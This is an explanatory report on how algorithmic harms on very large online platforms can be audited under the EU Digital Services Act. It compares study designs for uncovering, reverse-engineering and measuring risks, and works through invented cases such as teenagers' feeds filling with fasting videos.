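# Auditing algorithmic harms under the EU Digital Services Act: study designs, and how they compare with AI Act conformity assessment

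## What the Digital Services Act requires to be examined, and by whom

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a European Union law, signed in October 2022, that sets rules for online services carrying other people's content, including social networks, marketplaces, search engines and many smaller sites. Much of it covers matters such as complaints about illegal posts and the labelling of advertisements. A separate part applies only to the largest platforms and search engines. At least once a year, their operators must examine what harm their services may do to society, including through their algorithms. They must also act on what they find, pay for an independent audit and publish the results. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's public database of legislation, lists the Act as in force.

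The algorithms in question rank the posts in a feed, pick the advertisement next to them and flag content for removal. Researchers were investigating such systems from the outside years before the DSA existed, in a field called algorithm auditing. An algorithm audit is an empirical investigation of how an algorithmic system behaves and what harm it may cause. *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the audit studies of social science, which are field experiments designed to reveal discrimination.

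### Which services, and which risks

The special duties apply to services that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, a tenth of the population, and that the European Commission has designated. The duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company. The user count under the DSA (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022) includes people who only view content, with or without an account. Users are counted separately for each service, so one company can have several designated services. Designated services are called very large online platforms (VLOPs) or very large online search engines (VLOSEs). Their duties are nearly identical, so "very large platform" here covers both.

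Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) puts the total at 28 after the designations of August 2026. The European Commission lists AliExpress, the Chinese marketplace, with 104.3 million monthly users. Nearly half of the companies are not American, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission itself enforces the special duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

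Article 34 obliges the provider of each such service to "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks" that stem from its design, functioning or use. The assessment must cover four groups of risk. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, give some examples.

| Article 34(1) | Risk group | Illustrations in the recitals |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Spread of illegal content | Child sexual abuse material, illegal hate speech, sale of dangerous or counterfeit goods |
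| (b) | Negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and consumer protection | The design of algorithms, abusive complaints that silence speech, interfaces that exploit the inexperience of minors |
| (c) | Negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security | None in the recital on this group |
| (d) | Negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being | Coordinated disinformation about health, interface design that may stimulate addictive behaviour |

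For groups (b) and (c), and for most of (d), the effects may be "actual or foreseeable". Credible evidence that a feed is likely to harm teenagers is therefore enough to bring that risk within the article, even without proof that harm has occurred.

The provider must also consider whether and how five factors influence the risks: its recommender systems (the algorithms that choose and rank content) and any other relevant algorithm; its content moderation; its terms and conditions and how it enforces them; its systems for selecting and presenting advertisements; and its data practices. It must also consider deliberate manipulation, for instance through fake accounts, and regional and linguistic differences, so testing only in English is not enough. The article's opening sentence covers interface design as part of the design of the service as a whole, although it is not listed as a separate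 factor.

The Act lists kinds of "systemic risk" but does not define the term or say how to measure it. Its closest guidance is an instruction to weigh severity and probability, and a recital suggests considering how many people an effect could reach, whether it is reversible and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that such broad wording gives platforms extensive discretion, and that deciding what counts as a risk always involves value judgements. Its main example is disinformation, which regulators and researchers treat as one of the central systemic risks although neither Article 34 nor Article 35 contains the word. That consensus came from years of discussion among experts rather than from the text. Vague terms can gain an agreed meaning in this way, though companies with money and data have more influence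 over it. Because the terms are vague, an investigator who counts the extreme videos in a feed must still argue that they have a "negative effect on civic discourse".

### One yearly cycle

The first risk assessment is due on the day the duties begin, and a new one is due at least every year after that. A provider must also assess the risks before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on them, such as a major change to a feed. It must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to regulators on request. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, describe risk assessment as partly a form of internal audit and note that the law prescribes no method for it.

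Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the provider has identified. It gives eleven examples, including changing the interface, testing and adapting recommender systems, limiting certain advertisements and verifying users' ages. None is compulsory in itself. The provider must also consider how a measure affects fundamental rights, since a filter that catches more hate speech may also catch more lawful posts.

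Article 37 requires a compliance audit by an independent organisation, at the provider's expense. The audit covers all the provider's obligations under the Act's third chapter, not only those concerning algorithms, and any commitments it has made under codes of conduct. The Act bars auditors that have sold the provider related non-audit services in the previous twelve months, have audited it for more than ten consecutive years, or charge a fee that depends on the result. The provider must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The audit report gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is not "positive", the report includes recommendations, and the provider has one month to set out in writing how it will follow them or why it will not.

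Article 42 requires the provider to publish the results of the risk assessment, the mitigation measures, the audit report and its reply to the audit within three months of receiving the audit report. The provider may remove confidential information, or details that would weaken security, from the public version, but it must send regulators the full version with its reasons for the removals.

Outsiders therefore read about a service as it was some time ago. Snap's and YouTube's first assessments date from August 2023, but nineteen services published their first round of reports only in late 2024. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that many assessments focused on what users post and gave little attention to how the platforms' design contributes to risk. Companies had largely taken their own approaches and provided few figures.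 YouTube, for example, considered how its features might contribute to addictive behaviour in children and listed its screen-time tools, but did not say whether the tools work.

A European board of national regulators publishes a yearly overview of recurrent risks with the Commission. The first overview was 48 pages long and drew on data from the platforms, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*. A risk that the companies had overlooked could easily be missing from the overview too.

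### What Article 40 gives to outsiders

Regulators have the broadest access. The Commission can demand the data it needs to check compliance, and so can the Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority in the country where the platform has its EU establishment. Either can also require the provider to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them.

The European Commission (2025) sets out two routes for researchers to access platform data in its guidance. The first covers data that anyone can already see on the platform. It is open to university researchers and non-profit organisations, provided they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can keep the data secure and need it for research on systemic risks in the EU.

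Non-public data is reserved for vetted researchers, whom the Digital Services Coordinator has approved for a specific project. They must belong to a research organisation and undertake to publish their results free of charge. They may study both the risks themselves and whether a platform's countermeasures work. Article 40 does not mention studying countermeasures as a purpose for accessing public data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to a request, and may do so only if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must then propose an alternative.

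### Three parties and two kinds of audit

A platform, a compliance auditor and an outside researcher may all study the same feed. The platform has the code and usage records and can run experiments on real users, but it also chooses which risks to look for and has a commercial interest in the answer. A compliance auditor sees internal systems without belonging to the company, but its task is a legal one and the audited company pays for the work. Outside researchers choose their own questions, though they often see only what any user can see. Most published methods come from outside researchers, as Panigutti and colleagues observe, so auditors with inside access have few examples to follow.

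Terzis and colleagues complain that people use terms such as risk assessment, conformity assessment, compliance and auditing almost interchangeably. Algorithm audits and compliance audits are especially easy to confuse. Suppose a video platform introduces a new feed. A compliance auditor checks whether the provider assessed the risks diligently and before launch, and whether its countermeasures are reasonable. A researcher carrying out an algorithm audit opens accounts that imitate fourteen-year-olds and counts the videos about self-harm. The platform could receive a positive opinion from the compliance auditor even if the researcher finds some of these videos, because Article 35 requires reasonable and effective measures, not the absence of all harm.

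A compliance auditor may also use an algorithm audit as evidence, whether their own or someone else's. Panigutti and colleagues, writing partly for compliance auditors, sort algorithm audits into four study designs by aim: uncovering an unknown risk, finding out what drives an algorithm, examining an interface, or measuring a risk.

### A service in use and a model in a laboratory

Much technical research on fairness tests a model in isolation. Researchers give it a fixed set of examples under controlled conditions and compare, for example, its errors for women and for men. The DSA concerns models used inside a service, where results depend on more than the model.

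Users' reactions become the algorithm's next inputs, so the same recommender can behave differently in two countries, or in the same country a month later. The interface shapes those reactions. When Facebook added an angry emoji reaction to posts in 2016, the recommender gained a new signal to optimise for, which may have increased polarisation. A test of the ranking model on older data would have missed any such effect. What users see also depends on moderation, which removes some of what the recommender would have shown, and on the advertising system, which fills part of the screen by its own rules.

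Laboratory tests have one advantage over studies of a live service, because the tester can repeat them exactly and knows that the model produced the result. On a live service, many things change at once, the company may change the software during a study, and the algorithm's effect on an outcome is hard to separate from the effect of users' own choices.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is a product law. The company that develops a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must show that the system meets set requirements before it goes on the market or into use. This procedure is called conformity assessment. Terzis and colleagues note that for some uses, an outside "notified body" has to examine the documentation.

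### Bias and the parts of an experiment

To show that an algorithm causes a risk, or treats one group worse than another, an investigator needs a comparison. Suppose someone sends a letting agency two messages about each of 100 flats, identical except that one is signed with a common Dutch name and the other with a common Turkish name. The agency offers 60 viewings to the Dutch names and 45 to the Turkish names.

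The name is the *treatment*, which the investigator varies, and the number of viewings is the *outcome*, which the investigator measures. A *confounder* is a third factor that could explain a link between the two. If every Dutch-signed message went out in the morning and every Turkish-signed one in the evening, when some flats were already taken, the hour of sending might account for the whole gap. Sending the messages in random order avoids this problem.

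Chance can also produce a gap, because agents sometimes forget to reply, or reply to one message and overlook its twin. To measure this effect, the investigator repeats the exercise with Dutch names on both messages. The gap between these identical conditions is the *noise baseline*. The original gap of fifteen viewings is strong evidence that the names made a difference if the baseline is regularly two or three, but weak evidence if it is often twelve.

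A difference that remains after these checks is a *bias*, a systematic difference in how the agency treats groups of people. Whether it is also *discrimination* depends on the law. EU law forbids an agency to turn people away because of their ethnic origin. An agency that consistently prefers tenants without dogs is also biased, but that is usually legal.

On a platform, test accounts replace the letters. A researcher or a program runs these accounts to imitate users. One account might watch every dieting video to the end while the other skips them all, and the outcome could be the share of dieting videos in the next day's recommendations. Location, device and time of day are possible confounders. Two accounts that behave identically may still receive somewhat different feeds, so the study also needs identical pairs to determine how much of the difference came from the watching.

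## Choosing a study design

The experiment with the dieting videos can show whether watching them changes the next day's recommendations, but not whether the videos are worth worrying about or how much of this material teenagers see because of the algorithm. Those questions need different study designs. Panigutti and colleagues describe four, each a structured plan for investigating a risk linked to the use, design or functioning of an algorithm. They did the work at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, but the views in it are their own. Auditors have no legal duty to follow their work.

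### Four designs, sorted by purpose

The team carried out a narrative review, in which reviewers select and interpret the literature instead of trying to count all of it. They first identified the kinds of risk listed in Article 34 of the Digital Services Act and the parts of a platform that can add to them. They then drew search terms from the best-known papers on algorithm auditing, searched the academic databases Google Scholar and Scopus, and followed up references. They included journalism and reports by campaign groups as well as academic papers.

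This produced 300 studies. The reviewers screened the abstracts by hand and kept a study only if it set out a method for investigating algorithmic risks in digital services or gave a concrete example of such an investigation. Forty went forward to the first full review. The reviewers filled in a form on the strengths and limits of each, added papers from the reference lists, and worked out the categories in a series of meetings. Their published overview lists 13 risk-uncovering studies, 11 risk-measuring studies, nine reverse-engineering studies and seven interface design studies.

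Earlier classifications mostly sorted audits by how the auditor got the data. Panigutti and colleagues think this suited a time when researchers had little access to platforms' data. The DSA has widened that access for vetted researchers and compliance auditors. It also requires platforms to report the reasons for their moderation decisions to a public database, and very large platforms to keep a public archive of advertisements. An auditor who has the company's own records has little use for a category such as "scraping" (copying data from web pages with a program), but must still decide whether to look for an unknown harm or measure a known one.

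| Design | Question it answers | Who usually runs it | Evidence it yields | DSA articles it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-uncovering study | Is an algorithm causing harm that nobody has yet described? | Journalists, civil society groups, affected users | Anything from personal accounts to systematic investigations | 34 and 35 (risk assessment and mitigation) |
| Reverse-engineering study | Which inputs or internal steps drive the algorithm's behaviour? | Researchers | Measurements from controlled experiments | 26(3), 27, 28(2) and 38 (profiling and transparency) |
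| Interface design study | Which features steer users in ways that may add to a risk? | Specialists in human-computer interaction | Expert assessments, interviews, observation of users | 34 and 35 |
| Risk-measuring study | How much does the algorithm contribute to a given risk? | Researchers | Statistics from experiments or past records | 34 and 35 |

An investigator can check compliance with the articles in the reverse-engineering row by changing inputs and observing what happens. Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that does not rely on profiling, the automated analysis of a person's data. Article 26(3) bans advertising based on profiling with sensitive data such as religion or health, and Article 28(2) bans profiling-based advertising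 to minors. If a feed that supposedly involves no profiling changes with the user's viewing history, that is evidence of a breach, and nobody has to prove that a user was harmed.

The interface row is arguably incomplete. Panigutti and colleagues exclude deceptive design that poses no algorithmic risk, because it is outside the scope of their review. But Article 25 bans deceptive interfaces whether or not an algorithm is involved, and the same kind of study can provide evidence of a breach. *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) cites a €120 million fine on X, formerly Twitter, imposed partly for misleading "verified account" signals.

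### How one study leads to another

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *Auditing the Algorithms* (2025), a short summary of the review, describes risk-uncovering studies as a common first step in an audit. A user or a journalist notices something odd and publishes it. Researchers then vary inputs to learn which ones matter, so the next team knows what to control. If location turns out to change recommendations, for example, anyone measuring exposure to harmful videos must give all the test accounts the same location or vary it on purpose. An audit can also start with interface specialists who suspect that a feature such as autoplay weakens users' control over what they watch. A risk-measuring study can then measure the effect.

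This order is common but not required. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) describes a case in which the measurement came before the search for a driver. Huszár and colleagues at Twitter compared users of the algorithmic timeline with a control group that the company had kept off it. They found that the algorithm amplified mainstream right-wing posts more than mainstream left-wing ones, but they could not explain why. Outside researchers then collected posts and found a possible reason: more people interacted with the right-wing posts, some of them apparently to mock or express outrage. A regulator might have acted on the measurement alone, but would have had trouble choosing a remedy without some idea of the cause.

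A team can also repeat a measurement after the platform changes something, to check whether the change helped. This only works if the original team recorded its set-up in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

### Sorting by method, by auditor or by risk

The older classifications are still useful for other decisions. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed five kinds of audit: reading the code, questioning users or collecting what they see, scraping, running test accounts, and recruiting people to act as testers. These differ in the researcher's position in relation to the platform, which affects both control and legal exposure. Researchers who survey users or scrape pages assign nothing at random, so they have difficulty inferring causes, whereas those who run test accounts can decide exactly what differs between the accounts. The legal risk in 2014 came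 mainly from an American law against unauthorised computer access. Sandvig and colleagues remarked that it seemed absurd for a program acting as a user to be illegal when a person hired to act like a program was probably not. They still recommended recruited testers as the most promising method, partly because using them was probably legal.

They expected reading code to reveal less, because some harmful behaviour appears only when an algorithm processes particular data. Expert programmers had also publicly disagreed about what a published part of Reddit's ranking code did.

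According to Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra's *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (2025), Bandy's *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021) was the first systematic review of audits of public-facing algorithms. Bandy kept a similar list of methods and also sorted audits by the kind of misbehaviour: discrimination, distortion (such as a shop ranking its own products first), exploitation, and misjudgement (such as a moderation system leaving up illegal posts). Direct scraping was the most common method, and few audits covered advertising systems or discrimination against people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. A later systematic review found that most audits dealt with English-language content and Western democracies, which matters for a law covering 24 official languages. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, listed six methods for regulators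 and the questions each can help to answer.

Lists of methods are most useful once the purpose of the study is clear. Auditors can use test accounts to uncover a risk, find out what influences an algorithm's output or measure harm, so readers can't infer a study's purpose from its use of test accounts.

Other authors sort audits by the auditor's relation to the company. Audits are first-, second- or third-party depending on how independent the auditor is, and internal or external depending on the auditor's access to the system. An audit without the company's cooperation is sometimes called adversarial. These categories help readers decide how far to trust a result. Meßmer and Degeling recount a case in which researchers examined the candidate-screening software of Pymetrics, a recruitment technology company, from the inside. Critics later objected that the company had funded the researchers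 and that the audit covered only technical aspects. Readers need to know both how independent an auditor is and how much access they had, because one does not determine the other. Panigutti and colleagues, for example, count compliance auditors as third parties however much access they have, although the audited company pays them.

Meßmer and Degeling start from the harm. In their process, auditors first get to know the platform and decide whom to involve, then write risk scenarios, develop measurements, and evaluate and report the results. A scenario names an affected party, a characteristic of that party, a harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider impact. In their example, a young adult in a personal crisis sees far too many videos about self-harm in TikTok's "For You" feed, which may worsen the mental health crisis in that age group. Writing such scenarios is a good way to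 turn a phrase such as "mental well-being" into something an investigator can test.

They then rank possible measurements by difficulty and by "detectability", meaning how much of the scenario each can capture. Scraping the search results for self-harm terms for 30 days would give an idea of how much material there is. Test accounts posing as people aged 18 to 25, which scroll for an hour a day and pause on videos about depression, could show how quickly the feed adapts, but would reveal little about harm to real people. A survey of 1,000 regular users could reveal that harm, though young adults in crisis are hard to recruit. They suggest that scraping plus a survey might be enough to understand the recommender's impact. This is hard to accept, because neither method varies the recommender's inputs. They themselves say that user surveys yield no causal information about an algorithm, and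 that a count of videos may not reveal whether the platform contributes to the problem. If the scenario blames the feed, the test accounts are the method to keep, because they can vary those inputs.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin, took a narrower subject. Loi (2023), in *Making sense of the Digital Services Act*, sets out seven study designs on freedom of information and media pluralism. Four are really hypotheses, with no method attached:

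- platforms label some media as "authoritative" and so favour established outlets over small ones;
- outlets with the means to game the ranking gain prominence;
- outlets rank higher if they spend more on advertising or have agreements with the platform;
- word filters suppress media that write about subjects such as human trafficking or LGBTQ rights.

The three designs on content moderation each include an example method and a list of the data needed. The first tests whether the risk scores an algorithm gives posts match the judgement of moderators and independent reviewers. The second compares how often human moderators delete posts by different groups when the posts have the same score. The third traces changes to the moderation code to measure how often the company altered it after an outcome it disliked. All three depend largely on internal records, so the designs would make good first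 drafts of a data request under Article 40. The comparison between groups also requires the gender, politics or religion of the people who posted, sensitive information that a platform may not hold or may be reluctant to share.

Loi also proposes a formula for the size of a risk:

risk = *p* × *p′* × *v*(*C*)

Here *p* is the probability of an event, *p′* is the probability that the event has a harmful consequence *C*, and *v*(*C*) is how bad that consequence is. For a search engine, the event might be that a search returns links to news media. The consequence is harmful if the top results come only from dominant outlets, so *p′* is the share of these searches where that happens. A researcher can count that share but not how bad the consequence is. Meßmer and Degeling object to such calculations for harms such as damaged self-esteem, because they find a number too subjective and even "borderline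 cynical". They sort scenarios into high and normal priority instead. The ratio in Loi's formula is useful even to someone who shares their objection, as long as nobody treats the final product as a measurement.

### Four questions to ask before choosing

Panigutti and colleagues explain what each design is for but give no procedure for choosing between them. One can be built from four questions.

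1. *What do people already know?* If there are only odd experiences, start with a risk-uncovering study. If the harm is clear but its trigger is not, the next step is reverse engineering, or an interface design study if suspicion falls on a button or a layout. Once investigators know both the harm and its likely drivers, they can measure.

2. *What must the study show?* It may have to show that a harm occurs, that an input drives the algorithm, that a feature steers users, or that the algorithm adds a certain amount to a risk. Claims about causes are the most demanding. Harpenau and colleagues put causality first in their own procedure, because studies that only observe can seldom establish it. Someone usually has to feed inputs into the system or run a controlled experiment with users, and change one factor at a time.

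3. *Who has to be convinced?* A product team may change a button on the strength of an expert's opinion. A compliance auditor works under a separate EU regulation on audits, which requires samples that keep down the risk of overlooking a failure. In court, simplicity helps. Sandvig and colleagues observe that traditional discrimination audits relied on coin tosses and plain percentages so that a lawyer or judge could follow them. The legal duty matters too: a breach of Article 38 requires proof of how a feed works, while a case under Article 34 also needs an argument linking the finding to one of the listed risks.

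4. *What access is there?* This comes last because access mainly affects how to carry out a design. An outsider can test a recommender with accounts, or an advertising system by buying advertisements. Testing a moderation system with harmful posts is different and, as Harpenau and colleagues point out, usually needs the platform's help. If the access cannot support the claim, the investigator should make a smaller claim, for instance that self-harm videos are common in search results and not that the recommender promotes them.

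Harpenau and colleagues ask about causality, then the platform's support, then the general approach, then the metrics. This order suits a team that has already chosen a risk and an algorithm, but it is less useful to someone who has only a user's complaint.

The decision tree by Sekwenz and colleagues, published in September 2026, is for structuring a risk assessment under Article 34(1)(b) of the DSA, not for choosing a study. The assessor works through eight steps, from checking whether the DSA applies, through identifying the platform's subsystems and the people affected, to producing a report and a diagram. Along the way, the assessor records whether a subsystem interferes with a fundamental right, whether the interference is justified and how severe it is. The assessor still needs evidence to enter at each step.

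A trial of the tree also shows why the audience matters. The team had a language model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, play several institutions assessing the same case of sexualised images that AI had generated without the victims' consent. On non-discrimination, the platform's simulated compliance team rated the infringement 2 ("minimal"), the simulated Commission 3 and the simulated campaign group 5 ("extreme"). The team says such results are not empirical evidence, and the model may simply have reproduced stereotypes about companies and campaigners. But real assessors could easily disagree in the same way, so it is better to report the underlying facts separately from any judgement of severity.

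### Five cases

The cases below are invented.

| Case | Known so far | To be shown, and to whom | Access | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents notice that their daughters' feeds have filled with fasting tips | A few anecdotes | That this is more than coincidence; to the press and regulators | The girls' phones, with consent | Risk-uncovering |
| A platform offers a feed that it says ignores viewing history | The company's statement | Whether viewing history still changes the feed; to a compliance auditor | Test accounts, internal systems | Reverse-engineering |
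| A video app plans to reward teenagers for opening it every day | A prototype, with no users yet | Whether the reward could encourage compulsive use; to the company's risk team | Full internal access | Interface design, perhaps then risk-measuring |
| Researchers suspect that watching one conspiracy video brings more of them | Press reports | Whether this happens, and how strongly; to other researchers and the Commission | Test accounts | Reverse-engineering or risk-measuring |
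| A charity believes that a network deletes lawful posts in Arabic more often than lawful posts in German | Users' complaints | The size of the gap; to the Commission | Moderation records, requested by a university partner | Risk-measuring |

The daily reward calls for two study designs, one after the other. The company's assessment is due before launch, when there is no usage data, so specialists have to examine the prototype and perhaps watch a few people try it. They can conclude that the reward is likely to encourage compulsive use, but they cannot estimate by how much. The company could measure the effect by giving the feature to a random share of users. If the specialists have already raised a serious concern, running this experiment on teenagers is ethically doubtful, and it would be better to change the feature.

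For the conspiracy videos, the two designs use almost the same set-up. One group of test accounts watches a conspiracy video, a matching group watches something else, and the researchers compare what the platform recommends next. A reverse-engineering study counts how many recommendations differ, while a risk-measuring study also labels the recommended videos and counts the ones that promote conspiracies. One data set can serve both purposes, but the researchers should decide at the start whether to measure risk, because conspiracy videos may be rare among the recommendations and counting them may then require many more accounts.

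The charity could use deletion records, which would cover many real posts, but the Arabic and German posts may differ in subject, and users may report them at different rates. It could instead publish matched pairs of harmless posts in both languages. This would remove much of that problem, but the sample would be smaller and more artificial.

### Overlaps and gaps

As the conspiracy case suggests, reverse engineering and risk measurement differ little. In both, the investigator sets a scope, forms hypotheses, chooses a treatment and an outcome, controls confounders, establishes a noise baseline, collects data and runs statistical tests. When measuring risk, the investigator may also label content and check the study's assumptions, and can use past records without running an experiment. Harpenau and colleagues describe the steps of the two designs as a single sequence.

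Panigutti and colleagues call the taxonomy a flexible framework of modular components that investigators can combine and adapt. The difference between the two purposes still matters when interpreting a result. In one of the experiments they reviewed, following an account had the strongest influence on TikTok's recommendations. This finding is useful for building realistic test accounts, but it is not evidence that TikTok harms its users.

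The defining feature of a risk-uncovering study is its trigger, a chance encounter with harmful behaviour during ordinary use, rather than its method. The Wall Street Journal's investigation of TikTok therefore belongs here, even though the reporters used automated accounts, as a researcher measuring a risk might. The definition leaves no obvious place for a deliberate search for risks that no user has met yet. This is a gap for a company about to launch a feature, because Article 34 requires platforms to consider foreseeable effects. Risk scenarios like those Meßmer and Degeling write can help to fill it.

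Studies of code and internal documents also fit the review's taxonomy badly. The review defines reverse engineering as work done without direct access to the code or model, yet the review also aims to help compliance auditors, who may have that access. AlgorithmWatch's proposal to trace changes in moderation code therefore has no natural category. Harpenau and colleagues have a category for such work, documentation analysis. They also have one for user-centred studies, which examine how an algorithm affects people and whether it serves their interests, but they could not match it to either the experimental or the observational type of risk-measuring study. Panigutti and colleagues could fairly answer that a study's purpose does not depend on access, and that an auditor reading code to find out what determines a feed's content has the same aim as an outsider using test accounts. If so, rewording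 the definition would be a better fix than adding a fifth design to the taxonomy.

The authors acknowledge that they reviewed only published work, so the audits that platforms' own safety teams carry out are missing. They hoped that the companies' published risk assessments would make this work more visible, but the first reports contain few figures and have not helped much. This gap affects the taxonomy's account of who usually runs each design. Companies may well run more risk-measuring studies than universities do, since they can experiment on real users, but outsiders cannot check.

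The other limit is that the overview is a narrative review, which its authors say is less comprehensive than a systematic one. In a systematic review, the team fixes its search terms and selection rules in advance and tries to find every paper that meets them. Here the results depended more on which papers the authors already considered central, and another team might have chosen a different forty. A few missing papers would probably not change the division into four purposes, but they could matter more for the advice on good practice, especially for interface design, where the overview lists only seven works.

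Panigutti and colleagues expect the designs to work for generative AI too, because none is tied to a particular algorithm. Their worked examples come from Booking.com, TikTok, Facebook and YouTube, and none concerns a chatbot. The Commission designated ChatGPT in August 2026, so investigators now have a practical reason to test that expectation.

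## Finding a risk and turning it into a testable question

A risk-uncovering study starts by accident, so its first result is usually an anecdote, and researchers have to do a lot of work before they can measure what it describes.

### How users and journalists uncover risks

Panigutti and colleagues divide these studies into three stages. In *initiation*, someone encounters the harmful behaviour. In *hypothesising and testing*, they guess at an explanation and test it. In *awareness raising*, they tell other people, which often overlaps with testing because each new account of the behaviour adds information.

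In a *user-driven audit*, ordinary users do all this themselves. They form "folk theories", informal ideas of how an algorithm works, and test them as they use the service, without any experimental design. On the travel site Booking.com, for example, users noticed that the rating algorithm tended to inflate low review scores. They submitted varied scores to see what happened, then changed how they wrote reviews to alert others to the problem.

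This was fairly easy to test. Guests know which marks they gave and can see the score that appears, so a few attempts may be enough to reveal a gap between the two. Those attempts can't show how many hotels benefited or whether any traveller booked a worse room because of the gap.

The other form, the *investigative report*, is usually more organised and comes from journalists and campaign groups. The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg investigated TikTok after reporters learned that its recommender seemed to lead children and teenagers into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar and potentially harmful videos. The Journal used automated accounts, while Bloomberg interviewed experts and affected users.

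A feed is harder to test than a review score because it may depend on everything the user has watched before. The two newsrooms' methods partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Automated accounts can show that a feed narrows after certain behaviour, but they linger on every sad video, and real teenagers may not watch that way. Interviewing teenagers helps with that problem, although interviews can't establish that the feed caused their distress.

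Neither form shows how common a harm is. Reporters look where they expect problems, and the people who come forward have mostly had problems. Fifty complaints about a service with 45 million users could mean that fifty people are affected, or half a million. A lack of complaints is also weak evidence that there is no harm, since users can report only what they see. If a platform never shows a woman an advertisement for engineering jobs, she won't know there is anything to complain about.

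Such findings are still useful. A platform can recruit and guide users to look for problems it has overlooked, and a compliance auditor can check whether a risk that a newspaper uncovered appears in the next risk assessment. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), the group of national regulators behind the yearly overview of risks, also considers risks that companies have missed if several independent experts have corroborated them, so one newspaper investigation would probably not be enough. Anyone who wants others to corroborate a finding should keep dated screenshots, a note of what the user did beforehand, and a record of the times when nothing odd happened.

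### From a story to a scenario

In the invented case of the daughters whose feeds have filled with fasting tips, the parents might describe the problem as "harm to minors' wellbeing", which is close to the wording of Article 34 but too broad to test. One way to narrow it down is to use Meßmer and Degeling's risk scenarios, in which the investigator has to name the feature of the service, the affected group, the harm and the path that connects them.

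| Part | What the parents say | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | "The app" | The main video feed, excluding search and messages |
| Group | "Our daughters" | Girls aged 14 and 15 who have begun to watch dieting videos |
| Harm | "It's bad for them" | Repeated exposure to videos that encourage extreme food restriction |
| Path | "The algorithm pushes it" | The recommender treats long viewing as interest and shows more such videos; repeated exposure makes disordered eating more likely |

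Naming the feature matters because a platform has many recommenders. Meßmer and Degeling count at least six places where YouTube recommends something, each with its own development team and objectives. A finding about search results may not hold for the feed.

The group should be narrower than "teenagers", since an average over all of them could hide a serious effect on a few. Meßmer and Degeling suggest separating users with long-standing mental health conditions, users in an acute crisis and everyone else. Sekwenz and colleagues, in their paper on the decision tree, treat vulnerability as the result of a situation and of dependence on a platform rather than a fixed trait. The scenario above follows that idea by including a fourteen-year-old girl in the group only once she has started watching dieting videos.

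The same broad risk can lead to different harms. An app may also damage teenagers' wellbeing by keeping them from friends and family, whatever they watch, and then the outcome to measure would be hours of use. Or a platform may hide posts by people who write about living with a mental illness. A measure against the fasting videos could lead the platform to hide more of these posts, so this harm deserves its own scenario.

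Most vague claims about a risk fail because they don't specify how the harm comes about. Meßmer and Degeling give the example of political polarisation. The "filter bubble" theory attributes it to algorithms that show people ever more uniform content, while the "echo chamber" theory attributes it to the human tendency to seek out the like-minded. A study of filter bubbles must therefore exclude users' own preferences, while a study of echo chambers must include them. Research suggests that people have greatly overestimated both effects, and exposure to opposing views may itself polarise.

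In the fasting case, test accounts can show whether the platform spreads harmful videos, but not whether those videos damage the girls' health. The investigator needs clinical research or a study of real users to show that. Without either, the report should claim only exposure.

### Judging severity and probability

A team usually has more scenarios than it can afford to test. To rank them, Meßmer and Degeling apply the DSA's criteria of reach, reversibility and remedy, and consider what the platform already does about the harm. They give high priority to a scenario in which a recommender spreads false medical advice and a young adult swallows poison. Such harm may affect few people, but it is irreversible.

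Unless the platform specialises in something like fashion, advertisements that promote unhealthy body ideals get only normal priority because other media carry them too. This reasoning is doubtful. If television does the same damage, it is harder to say how much the platform adds, but the viewer is still harmed just as much.

The fasting scenario would rank high, since the girls are young and eating disorders can last for years. Its probability is still a guess, because the parents' stories show that such feeds exist but not how common they are. The investigator should revise the estimate once there are measurements.

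The decision tree goes into more detail where fundamental rights are at stake. The assessor divides the platform into four layers: what users see, the logic that ranks and matches, the technical infrastructure, and the rules and their enforcement. In each layer, the assessor looks for interference with a right. Interference is a matter of degree, and it counts as a violation only if nothing justifies it. For example, if the video platform deletes every post about fasting, it interferes with creators' freedom of expression. The assessor then asks whether the rule is public and clear, whether it has a legitimate aim, and whether a milder measure would be enough, such as leaving the posts up but not recommending them to minors.

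The assessor rates the interference itself for severity, scope, duration and reversibility. Separate ratings cover the practical consequences, meaning loss of wellbeing or money and whether people can recover from it. The assessor also records the strength of the evidence separately. This is sensible, because a combined score could give a grave risk with thin evidence the same middling result as a mild risk with good evidence.

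Ratings still depend on raters interpreting the terms in the same way. In the trial where a language model played several institutions, the simulated compliance team rated "financial loss" at 4, while the simulated auditor and national coordinator rated it at 2. Sekwenz and colleagues suspect that the compliance team was rating the platform's own losses and the other two were rating users' losses. A one-line definition of whose losses to count might have prevented the difference.

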